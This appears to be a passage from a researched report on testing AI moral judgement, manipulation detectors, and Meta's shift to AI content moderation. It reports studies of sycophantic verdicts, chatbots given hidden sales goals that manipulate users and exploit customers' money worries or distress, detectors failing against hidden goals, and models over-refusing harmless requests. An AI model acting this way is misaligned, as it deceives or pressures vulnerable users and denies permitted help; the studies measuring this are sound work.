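Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had done. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's list covered 89% of the content of the philosophers' list, GPT-5.4's covered 88%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's covered 84%. When the same models answered the dilemmas, they scored between 68 and 72. Models therefore seem able to identify more of what matters in a case than they include in an answer.

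Zhu and Lazar also think that many of the philosophers' criteria were badly written. The instructions called for criteria that most good responses would meet, but many were tied to one line of argument or combined several demands. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite these and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria, and every model's score rose.

| Model | Score on the original criteria | Score on the rewritten criteria |
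|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| Average of all 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |

Gemma 3 4B, a tiny model by current standards, scores level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have a good grasp of moral considerations. It could also mean that the rewritten criteria are so general that almost any sensible essay meets them. AI systems also did the rewriting, reviewing and grading, so any blind spot they share would go unnoticed. The new scores make it hard to argue that models are bad at this kind of analysis, but they can't show which model is best or whether any is better than a person.

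Considerations that only the models listed outnumbered those that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one. Much of this surplus was advice on how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions, which some philosophers would not count as moral considerations. The models also mentioned uncertainty and the limits of one's own perspective far more often than the philosophers did. However, on *MORU*, a benchmark of moral reasoning under uncertainty, all ten models were weak on intellectual humility, including GPT-5.2, which had the highest overall score.

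### Competence or imitation

When a model is trained on much of the internet, its training data includes the classic moral dilemmas and commentary on them. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explained in UAB Reporter (2026) why current tests cannot distinguish between the two.

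The difference matters even to someone who cares only about getting good answers. A hospital would want to know that an AI system will handle cases unlike any in the test before letting it help decide who receives a donated organ. Haas and colleagues think competence is likely to be the best evidence of that.

One recommendation is to test a model on questions it has never seen, because it might have memorised its answers to familiar ones. One proposed question involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A competent model would consider whether anybody was deceived or harmed, while one that merely imitated what people write about complicated families might respond as if the question were about incest.

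Another difficulty is that many considerations interact, and which of them matter depends on the context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie keeps a surprise party secret. Testers can therefore vary the details of one scenario and check whether the system's verdict changes only when it should. The verdict should change if the lie hides an affair instead of a party, but not if the person lies on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

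The last problem Haas and colleagues raise is that moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life. They do not think a clever test can solve this, and suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. For example, panels in Lagos, Seoul and Stockholm could each decide what advice would be acceptable for a woman who does not want to take in her elderly father. A model would pass in each city if it gave advice that the city's panel accepted. But these tests would have the same weakness as other measures of agreement, because a panel may accept something unjust.

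Chiu and colleagues took a different approach to pluralism by testing whether models could reason within an assigned moral theory, using 150 dilemmas and five theories. Models did best with Kantian ethics, which centres on duties, and utilitarianism, which centres on consequences, averaging about 65% on both. They averaged 58% on virtue ethics and 57% on contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. All five theories are Western, as are almost all the frameworks in the studies that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed.

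May does not believe current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Lazar thinks today's models probably reason about morality better than the median person. The two views are compatible. Lazar mostly tests whether a model can recognise and understand reasons, and scores its answers by whether they are well argued and socially acceptable. May wants evidence that the reasons produce the answers.

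### The same dilemma in different words

Suppose a hospital has one ventilator. Mr Hall is on it and has a 20% chance of surviving. Ms Reid has just arrived and would have an 80% chance with it. Whoever goes without it will die. If a doctor asks an AI evaluator who should get the ventilator, the answer should not depend on how she phrases the question.

| Version of the question | What a consistent judge would do |
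|---|---|
| "Should I move the ventilator to Ms Reid?" | Answer yes or no |
| "Should I leave the ventilator with Mr Hall?" | Give the opposite answer |
| "Case 1: move it. Case 2: leave it. Which is right?" | Choose the same patient as before |
| The same choice, labelled (A) and (B) | Choose the same patient again |
| "In one sentence, what should I do?" | Choose the same patient again |
| Mr Hall's chance is now also 80% | Possibly change its verdict |

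A model that tends to answer "no" would advise leaving the ventilator with Mr Hall in the first version and taking it away from him in the second. The doctor would probably ask only once, so she wouldn't know that a different verb would have reversed the advice.

Language models' moral judgements have often changed with the wording or format of a question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' responses, and concluded that earlier findings about LLMs' moral judgements could not be upheld. Haas and colleagues describe research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief open answer. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey by Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, reports a 2024 study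 in which leading models gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a dilemma only 60–80% of the time.

The language of the question can also affect how well a model reasons. According to MINT Lab, GPT-4 reasoned about as well in Spanish, Russian and Chinese as in English on a standard psychological test, while ChatGPT and a chat version of Llama 2 did no better than chance in Hindi. Another study, which tested driverless-car and similar dilemmas in 107 languages, found no strong evidence that models treated some languages worse than others. These models are all old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

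The table would not reveal a bias towards inaction, because a model that always chose to leave things as they are would pick Mr Hall in the first five versions and look consistent. To expose the bias, a tester has to change which option requires no action. Suppose the hospital's software will reassign the ventilator to Ms Reid at noon unless the doctor stops it. If a model that previously chose Mr Hall now advises the doctor to let that happen, it favours inaction regardless of which patient benefits. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that LLMs show amplified versions of human biases in moral decisions, including this one.

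Not everyone would call this a bias. Many philosophers think it is worse to take a ventilator away from a patient than to fail to give him one, so they would not expect the two versions to get the same answer. A test for bias has to assume that some difference is morally irrelevant, and people disagree about which differences are. Cheung and her colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing models with people. They found that models lean further towards inaction than people do, and that finding does not depend on how far anyone should lean.

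Lazar reports a test of whether newer models' preferences are coherent. His team wrote sets of seven statements in which each was clearly better than the one before, much as saving 20 lives is better than saving 10. The team had models choose between each statement and unrelated ones, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed in half the trials. A coherent model should choose a statement more often as it gets better. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They were less coherent on subjects further from that training, which is a concern if models are used to evaluate unfamiliar cases.

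### Rules that deserve to be broken

A platform's AI evaluator usually applies rules that someone else wrote. If a rule is absurd or unjust in a particular case, a good human moderator may notice and say so. Lazar's lab tested whether chatbots would notice. It wrote requests for help getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, where helping would hurt nobody, and other requests that a model should refuse.

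OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate. Grok, by contrast, helped with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two kinds better than the others, but they also tended to side with bad rules. Lazar attributes this tendency to the way companies train their models and thinks better training could fix it. Until it does, an evaluator with this tendency might keep following a badly drafted rule that requires it to remove posts in which victims describe their abuse.

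### When users ask whether they were wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It is a particular danger when someone describes a quarrel and asks who was to blame, because the person asking is one of the parties. Researchers often study such questions with posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong.

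MINT Lab summarises a 2025 study in which seven LLMs judged more than 10,000 of these posts. Claude Haiku cleared the writer in 86.9% of cases, while Llama 2 found the writer at fault in 79.2%. If both models judged the same posts, they must have reached opposite verdicts on at least 66% of them. Someone who wanted reassurance could have got it by choosing the right chatbot. Taken together, the seven models came close to the human consensus, although no single model did.

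Claude Haiku's figure looks like flattery, but it might only reflect a lenient standard. A researcher could check by retelling each story from the other person's point of view, with the same facts. A lenient model might reasonably clear both people if the quarrel was a misunderstanding. But if a man has read his girlfriend's diary, and a model tells him that he was right to worry and tells her that he had no right to look, the model is agreeing with whoever is typing.

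Users can try a rough version of this test themselves by describing the quarrel as if they were the other person. It works only if they include the facts that make their own conduct look bad, and people who want to hear that they were right have a strong reason to leave those facts out.

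## How well AI systems detect manipulation

Researchers can test manipulation detectors on chatbots to which they have given hidden instructions, such as to sell a product, so they know which chatbots were told to manipulate. Researchers who test moral judgement lack this advantage, because they can't look up whether, for example, a woman ought to take in her elderly father. But the instructions don't fully determine which conversations are manipulative, since a chatbot may fail to manipulate despite its instructions or manipulate without any. Researchers therefore also ask people to label conversations, or measure whether the conversations changed anyone's mind. A detector can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

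### From a sentence to a warning

Forethought's sketch of "rhetoric highlighting", a tool that would underline loaded language and explain each flag in a line, divides detection into five steps. For example, a sales chatbot might tell a shopper, "Most people who try free apps give up within a week, and after the month you've had, I'd hate for you to lose more time."

1. **Split the text into claims, including implied ones.** The chatbot has stated that most people give up on free apps within a week. It has implied that people stick with paid apps for longer, and that waiting would harm the shopper.
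2. **Retrieve sources.** The software looks up how quickly people abandon both kinds of app.
3. **Classify tactics.** Classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories, look for moves such as emotionally loaded language and selective use of figures.
4. **Rate severity.** The software estimates how much each problem could mislead the reader.
5. **Choose what to flag.** The tool shows the flags that are most serious and easiest to understand, and avoids repeating itself.

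If people abandon paid apps just as quickly, the chatbot's statement is true but misleading, and only the search for sources would reveal this. Rating severity involves some moral judgement, in this case about how bad it is to mention the shopper's difficult month.

Forethought assumes that someone reads a page of 20 sentences in two minutes, and so gets through 600 sentences in an hour. If the tool calls an LLM five times for each sentence, and each call uses 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the total is:

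600 × 5 × 1,000 = 3,000,000 tokens per hour of reading

Forethought's estimate of at least $1 an hour rests on this figure, though it thinks that five calls per sentence is probably excessive.

Researchers mostly use a simple test in which they give a model a conversation and ask whether it contains manipulation. This may take only one model call per message. A model used this way can spot a guilt trip, but it will miss a misleading statistic unless it knows the relevant facts.

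### Scores against human labels

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are right, and recall is the share of manipulative cases that it flags. If a platform carries 100 manipulative messages and a detector flags 50 messages, 40 of them correctly, the detector's precision is 80% and its recall is 40%.

A detector can get perfect recall by flagging nearly everything. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) compared nine openly available models on 90 chatbot replies, 30 of which the researchers had scripted to be manipulative. One model caught all 30 but also flagged 54 of the other 60, so its precision was only 36%. The model the researchers chose, Llama 3.3 70B, had 85% precision and 93% recall.

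MentalManip, an early test from 2024, used about 4,000 snippets of film dialogue. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue* that GPT-4 Turbo classified 72.4% of cases correctly after seeing a few examples. Llama 2 13B reached 76.8% after training on the dataset. Both models are long out of date, and film dialogue differs from the language of sales chatbots. MultiManip, a 2025 dataset that Shen and colleagues list among earlier work, used 220 conversations from reality television.

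For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B write conversations in which a chatbot tried to steer a user towards something, such as a premium upgrade or a particular vote in a referendum. Some prompts named a tactic for the chatbot to use, such as guilt-tripping. Others told it only to be persuasive or only to be helpful. Seven people then labelled the conversations.

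| Instruction to the chatbot | Conversations that people labelled manipulative |
|---|---|
| Use a named manipulative tactic | 84% |
| Be persuasive | 75% |
| Be helpful | 10% |

A company could therefore end up with a manipulative chatbot without asking for one. People found gaslighting, or making someone doubt their own judgement, in 56% of the "persuasive" conversations, more often than any other tactic.

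Contro and colleagues trained a small model on these conversations, and it detected manipulation about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when given no training examples. A small model could run on the user's own device, which is useful for privacy. But Contro and colleagues considered neither model reliable enough for real-world oversight.

Manipulation appears to be harder to detect in speech than in text. Chen and colleagues turned MentalManip's film dialogues into audio with synthetic voices and tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model that processes sound. It flagged 87 of 250 manipulative clips and 16 of 90 innocent ones. Its recall was 34.8% and its precision was 84.5%, but flagging every clip would have given a precision of 74%.

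Nearly 80% of the model's correct flags were for either intimidation or "persuasion or seduction". Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was responding to a stern or warm voice and missing tactics that depend on what the speaker says. In pilot trials, other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged clips with no manipulation so often that the researchers excluded these models from the main test. A tool that screened phone calls for fraud would need to do much better, since a competent fraudster can sound like a polite bank clerk.

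### When the labellers disagree

To find out how consistent their labels were, Contro and colleagues had three people label each of 100 conversations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The labellers' agreement on whether a conversation was manipulative was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Their agreement on individual tactics ranged from 0.59 for peer pressure down to 0.17 for negging, which means undermining someone's confidence with remarks such as backhanded compliments.

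Suppose two people each call 80% of conversations manipulative. If they labelled at random at that rate, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A score of 0.61 means that their agreement is 61% of the way from 68% to 100%, or about 88%. A detector that copied one of them perfectly would appear wrong about 12% of the time when scored against the other.

Alpha can understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, as it was in this dataset. Gwet's AC1, which is designed to handle this imbalance, is 0.80 for manipulation in general and 0.50 for negging. Even by this measure, a warning that names a tactic is much more open to dispute than a general warning of manipulation.

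Some of the disagreement surely comes from carelessness, which more labellers or better training could reduce. But people who read a message carefully can also disagree about it. In the case of the man who asks an old friend for a third loan, they might disagree about how much gratitude she owes him, and more labellers would not settle that.

Researchers often leave out disputed cases. Chen and colleagues used only conversations on which all the original labellers agreed. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the cases in which a user would most want help. A detector could instead estimate what share of people would call a message manipulative. For a disputed message, "About half of readers would call this manipulative" is a more accurate warning than "manipulative", though it is only a prediction of opinion, and the readers who disagree may be right.

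### Whether detectors track changes of mind

Shen and colleagues compared detectors' scores with how much people's views changed after talking to an AI assistant. Their 1,035 participants, from the US and UK, each chose an everyday question to ask the assistant, such as whether to start investing. They filled in a questionnaire about their values and personality, then rated a statement related to their question from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. After five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o, they rated the statement again.

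The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions. GPT-4o had harmful hidden instructions, prosocial hidden instructions or none, and in each case it either received the participant's questionnaire answers or did not. A harmful instruction might be to encourage unnecessary spending, and the prosocial counterpart might be to point out cheaper options.

Ratings rose by 3.3 points on average, but they varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. The median participant hardly moved.

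Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four earlier projects, including MentalManip. Of the nine resulting scores, only a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5 correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and that correlation was weak (0.137). The other eight correlations were close to zero. The tactics GPT-4o detected in a conversation were therefore a poor indicator of whether it had changed the participant's mind.

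Next, the researchers asked four models to predict each participant's second rating. The correlations between the predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, although it underestimated the average change, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B overestimated it. Giving the models information about participants' personalities and backgrounds did not consistently improve the predictions.

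It is unfair to compare this result with the detectors' much weaker one, because only the predictors had each participant's first rating. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95, so a model could predict part of the change from that rating alone, without reading the conversation. The predictions were also rough. GPT-4o's error was about 20 points on a measure that gives large misses extra weight, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone.

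### Whether belief change is the right standard

A detector that tracked belief change perfectly would detect persuasion, whether honest or not. Suppose a chatbot with no hidden instructions shows a shopper a well-run trial in which free mental health apps worked as well as paid ones. Her belief that paid apps are better may fall by 40 points, though nobody has manipulated her. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which conversations with an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A detector that flags large belief changes would flag those conversations too.

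Manipulation can also work without changing beliefs. If a chatbot makes a customer feel guilty about cancelling a subscription, he may keep paying while still thinking it a waste of money. Pressure accounts of manipulation address this kind of case, but rating his beliefs before and after the conversation would not detect it.

Shen and colleagues accept that the earlier detectors may be good at classifying language, their intended task. Which task matters more depends on who is using the detector. A regulator enforcing Article 5 of the AI Act needs evidence of a technique's actual or likely effects, while a shopper wants to know about an attempt at manipulation before it works.

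An alternative is to ask whether people keep a new belief once they know how they came to hold it. Shen and colleagues told participants about the hidden instructions at the end of the study, and a future experiment could collect a third rating after that disclosure. People should mostly keep beliefs that rested on good evidence, but some would reject sound advice because the adviser had a motive. Davidson's comparison of how well a technique works for truths and for falsehoods avoids that problem, but it can only be used on questions with settled answers.

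### Tactics and outcomes in the Google DeepMind study

Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulative tactics and their effects separately, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one group. With another, they gave no such instruction and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

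Afterwards, participants could act on their views. Those who had discussed a policy could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaigning organisation that the researchers had invented.

Akbulut and colleagues used an LLM to search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. Policy was the only domain in which they had checked the LLM against human labels. The LLM found at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal.

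Even so, the policy studies found no significant difference between the two versions in their effect on participants. Both changed people's beliefs and led them to sign petitions more often than the cards did. In the other domains, instructions to manipulate sometimes made a difference. They led more people to harden their existing view about an investment, and more people to reverse their view about a supplement.

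Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it disparaged other people or encouraged distrust of the participant's surroundings. This doesn't prove that fear backfires, because the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not adjust these exploratory results for the number of comparisons they made.

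A company that asked only for results could therefore have a chatbot that a tactic detector flagged much less often but that was about as influential. That influence might be legitimate, since the model may have persuaded people with facts. Counting tactics can't show whether it was legitimate, because the count doesn't include omissions, such as failing to mention a cheaper fund.

Outcomes also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. Developers who trained a model on data from British users to predict belief change would have little reason to trust its predictions in India.

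### Warnings during the conversation

Even an accurate warning is of little use if people ignore it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this with 150 people, who used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers scripted 10 of the chatbot's 28 replies to contain a dark pattern (a manipulative design technique). In one reply, the chatbot praised a hotel at length and described a better-rated, cheaper one in a single flat sentence.

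A separate model read each exchange. In two groups, when the model detected a dark pattern, an animated dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the participant to reconsider. Two other groups received only a briefing beforehand.

| Help that participants received | How often they followed the manipulated suggestion |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on dark patterns | 60.0% |
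| A briefing, plus an exercise in writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warnings made a statistically significant difference. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw these warnings. However, each group had just 30 people, and the experiment did not show that dismissible warnings worked better than warnings that required an answer.

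Participants could also flag suspicious replies themselves, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the warnings did not increase flagging. Flattery was especially effective. Participants flagged only 4% of flattering replies and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with them. The warnings seem to have changed people's choices without making them better at recognising manipulation, although some participants may have seen no point in flagging a reply the dog had already barked at.

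In the group with dismissible warnings, about a third of the alerts concerned replies that the researchers had not scripted to be manipulative. Most of these were probably false alarms, since two people who checked a sample each found manipulation in only 2% of unscripted replies. The false alarms make the main result harder to interpret, because the warnings may have made people wary of everything the chatbot suggested. The measure covers only manipulated suggestions, so it can't show whether people also rejected good ones.

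### Customers who reveal a weakness

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model to advise an airline customer who was choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund and had said that money was extremely tight. The model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers secretly told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

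The researchers repeated this procedure with 15 models and 540 situations. They recorded which of two options a model recommended by itself, then gave it the goal of promoting the other one. Each customer's message came in matched versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". This allowed them to measure how far a hidden goal led models to target vulnerable people:

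targeting = (rise in exploitation among vulnerable customers) − (rise in exploitation among matched customers)

A reply counts as exploitation if it uses what the customer disclosed as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option. Averaged over the nine openly available models, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 for distressed ones. Customers who said they knew little about the subject fared slightly better than those who said they knew a lot. Of the 15 models, 14 promoted the hidden goal and 12 exploited distress or money worries. GPT-6.1-sol, the one model not counted as promoting the goal, did so in at most 2.1% of its replies.

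LLMs without special training were poor at telling exploitation from ordinary sales talk, averaging at most 62% on test sets where guessing would score 50%. Small models that Jiang and colleagues trained for the task scored 79% when given only the chatbot's reply, and 83% when also given the customer's message. The training replies came only from openly available models, but the detectors worked at least as well on replies from GPT and Gemini models. A regulator could therefore build such a detector without the cooperation of the companies it was investigating.

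The detectors worked less well for vulnerable customers, who needed them most. One of the best detectors missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative replies that openly available models gave to vulnerable customers, depending on the vulnerability, but 8% to 16% of those to matched customers who were not vulnerable. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because sympathetic and exploitative replies both mention the customer's troubles and so share most of their words. The detectors also did worse when a customer disclosed a kind of vulnerability that was missing from the training data.

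As in other studies, the people who labelled the data sometimes disagreed. Two people judged whether the chatbot was pushing an option and whether it was exploiting the customer in 300 replies, and they agreed on both questions for 252 of them. Counting only those 252, the LLMs that labelled the full dataset matched the people's judgements about exploitation 96% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether detectors could tell if a push came from the company's instructions or from the model itself. The score is how often a detector ranks a randomly chosen company-driven push above one that the model made unprompted, so guessing scores 50%. On replies from openly available models, the detectors scored 95% when the chatbot had an undisguised goal, but 61% when it also had instructions to hide the goal. They scored 53% on closed models with hidden goals. Two human annotators did little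 better, judging 56% and 66% of a small sample correctly. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised the closed-model score to 84%.

So a transcript can be good evidence that a chatbot exploited someone but poor evidence that the company told it to. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require companies to register their chatbots' commercial goals, so that investigators could look them up.

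### Why most flags can be wrong

The base rate is how common manipulation is among the messages a detector examines. Suppose a platform carries 100,000 messages and 1% of them are manipulative. Its detector catches 90% of the manipulative messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 1,000 | 900 |
| Innocent | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,850 |

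Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are correct, or about 15%. A user who received 100 such messages a day would see roughly one correct warning and five false ones. That many false warnings might be tolerable if users could easily dismiss them, but not if each flag closed an account.

If *p* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of innocent messages that the detector flags, then:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

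Researchers' test sets usually contain much more than 1% manipulation, which makes precision look better. The last column below shows three real results recalculated for a base rate of 1%, assuming the detectors miss manipulation and flag innocent cases at the same rates as in the tests.

| Test | Base rate in the test | Recall | Precision in the test | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
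| Chen and colleagues, audio clips | 74% | 35% | 85% | 2% |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues, choosing a model | 33% | 93% | 85% | 10% |
| Jiang and colleagues, customer chats | 9% | 67% | 65% | 16% |

Developers can raise a detector's precision by setting a higher threshold for flagging, but it will then miss more manipulation. They can also have a second detector check the flags. If the second had the same error rates as the one in the illustration, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would confirm 810 of the 900 correct flags and about 248 of the 4,950 false ones, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be right. Two LLMs trained on similar text will often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

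A detector's flags are also more often right when the messages it examines are more likely to be manipulative. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, it did so in 30.3% of its replies. At that rate, about 89% of the illustrative detector's flags would be right. A regulator who already has complaints about a chatbot can therefore trust each flag much more than a platform that scans everything can.

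A detector can help to show that a chatbot manipulates people even if its individual flags are unreliable. Suppose a regulator runs the illustrative detector on 10,000 replies from each of two chatbots. One never manipulates anyone and gets about 500 flags, all of them false. The other manipulates in 9% of its replies and gets about 1,265 flags. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large. But the comparison would be misleading if the detector flagged non-manipulative replies from one chatbot more often than from the other. That could easily happen if one of them served people in debt and often mentioned their money worries sympathetically.

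## How AI systems compare with the institutions they replace

A detector that is often wrong may still be better than whoever did the job before it. Many people who come before a real court or review team are treated much worse than they would be by an ideal tribunal, which would have time to listen and explain its decisions well. Comparing AI evaluators with that ideal can therefore be misleading.

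### Judges, queues and moderators

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared how often US immigration judges granted asylum to people from the same country. In the Miami court, one judge granted it to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

If these two judges heard comparable cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 in every 100. Assuming each case has one right outcome, one of them would have been wrong each time they disagreed, so their average error rate would have been at least 41.5%. Researchers can calculate this without knowing the right outcomes, so inconsistency is one of the few failings they can measure even where those outcomes are disputed. The gap between judges is usually smaller than in this extreme pair. An LLM that always gave the same answer to the same file would remove the inconsistency, but it could do that by refusing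 almost everyone, as the first judge did.

The same courts are also slow. They had about 3.7 million cases pending at the end of 2024, according to TRAC, a research organisation that tracks US government data. With roughly 700 judges, that was more than 5,000 cases each. A family that has waited four years might well prefer a quick, slightly less reliable decision, unless a mistake would send them back to danger.

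Human moderation can also harm the people who do it. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-Being* (2024), a survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues, found that moderators who saw distressing material more often reported more psychological distress and secondary trauma, meaning symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering. A single survey can't prove that the material caused the distress, but moderators themselves say that it does. Former moderators in Kenya who worked for Meta through outside firms described post-traumatic stress after rating extremely violent footage for $1.50 an hour, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*.

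Sparing people from reviewing harmful posts would be a benefit even if the software were no more accurate than they are, but the benefit depends on which posts the software handles. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reports that Meta was using LLMs to screen out posts that almost certainly broke no rules, so that reviewers could concentrate on the rest. This saves time, but it probably also means each reviewer spends more of the day looking at the worst material.

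### Content moderation at Meta

Meta has used AI to filter violent extremist posts since 2017, alongside human reviewers, many of whom worked for contractors such as Accenture. In March, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of the work in the next few years, once they had consistently outperformed its existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes these systems as built on LLMs.

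Meta reported impressive early results. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which any review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Software is well suited to spotting fraud because the evidence is often scattered. A login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile may each look harmless to a reviewer, but together they suggest that someone has stolen the account. These are mostly questions of fact, though, so success with them is weak evidence that an LLM can tell a cruel joke from harassment.

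The Financial Times reported that LLMs had replaced roughly half of all human moderation requests at Meta in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Insiders suggested that the main motive was to help pay for Meta's AI investments, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta denies this and says the reason is quality, citing its own tests in which LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more real violations.

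Some employees told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless posts or hid them from other users, and that the rollout was too fast for the amount of oversight. More employees spoke to the Guardian in November 2026, and Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) relays their account. They said that some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size, that the systems often misread context, especially in languages other than English, and that users who lost a post or an account found it much harder to reach anyone who could restore it. Știrile ProTV reports that one employee tried to raise problems with particular moderation teams and found that the teams no longer existed. Neither Meta nor these employees, who were anonymous and had watched colleagues lose their jobs, are neutral sources.

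There is little outside evidence on how AI moderation compares with human moderation. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, logged 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Infobae attributes 514 of them to Meta's platforms, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) attributes all 657 to Meta. Even the lower number is almost five times the monthly rate of 2025, when the group counted 210 in total. Some of the increase may come from more people knowing where to report a lost account, and it's impossible to tell from the log how many removals were mistakes or whether AI made them. In Brazil, for example, supporters of President Lula lost Instagram accounts shortly before an election. Meta said that most removals there followed court orders or election rules, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى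 السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

### What counts as a mistake

Suppose Meta's reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of which break the rules. On one reading of the company's figures, LLMs reviewing the same material would remove 990 posts that break the rules and 87 that don't, instead of 100. Fewer people would lose posts that broke no rules, and fewer would see abuse. Detectors usually reduce one of these errors by increasing the other, so a system that reduced both would be a real improvement.

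Meta hasn't published enough information for anyone to check that interpretation. Infobae found no independent verification and no description of how the company ran its tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. If the 13% figure comes from the same kind of comparison, a mistake is a decision that those reviewers would not have made. This is a sensible way to test whether software applies Meta's rules as Meta intends, but it won't reveal that a rule is unjust or that the reviewers misunderstand a dialect.

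Moderation can also get worse for some users even when the average improves. Suppose English-language posts account for 80% of reviewers' mistakes. If LLMs make 20% fewer mistakes in English and 15% more in all other languages together, the total falls by 13%. Meta's figure and the employees' complaint about other languages would then both be right. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the old ones covered around 80 languages, but these figures don't measure how well the systems judge posts in each language.

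A system with a lower error rate can still wrongly remove more posts if it reviews more material. If the LLMs in the first example reviewed twice as much material as the human reviewers, they would wrongly remove 174 posts instead of 100, but they would also catch 1,980 violations instead of 900. Someone would have to decide whether catching the additional violations justified the additional wrongful removals.

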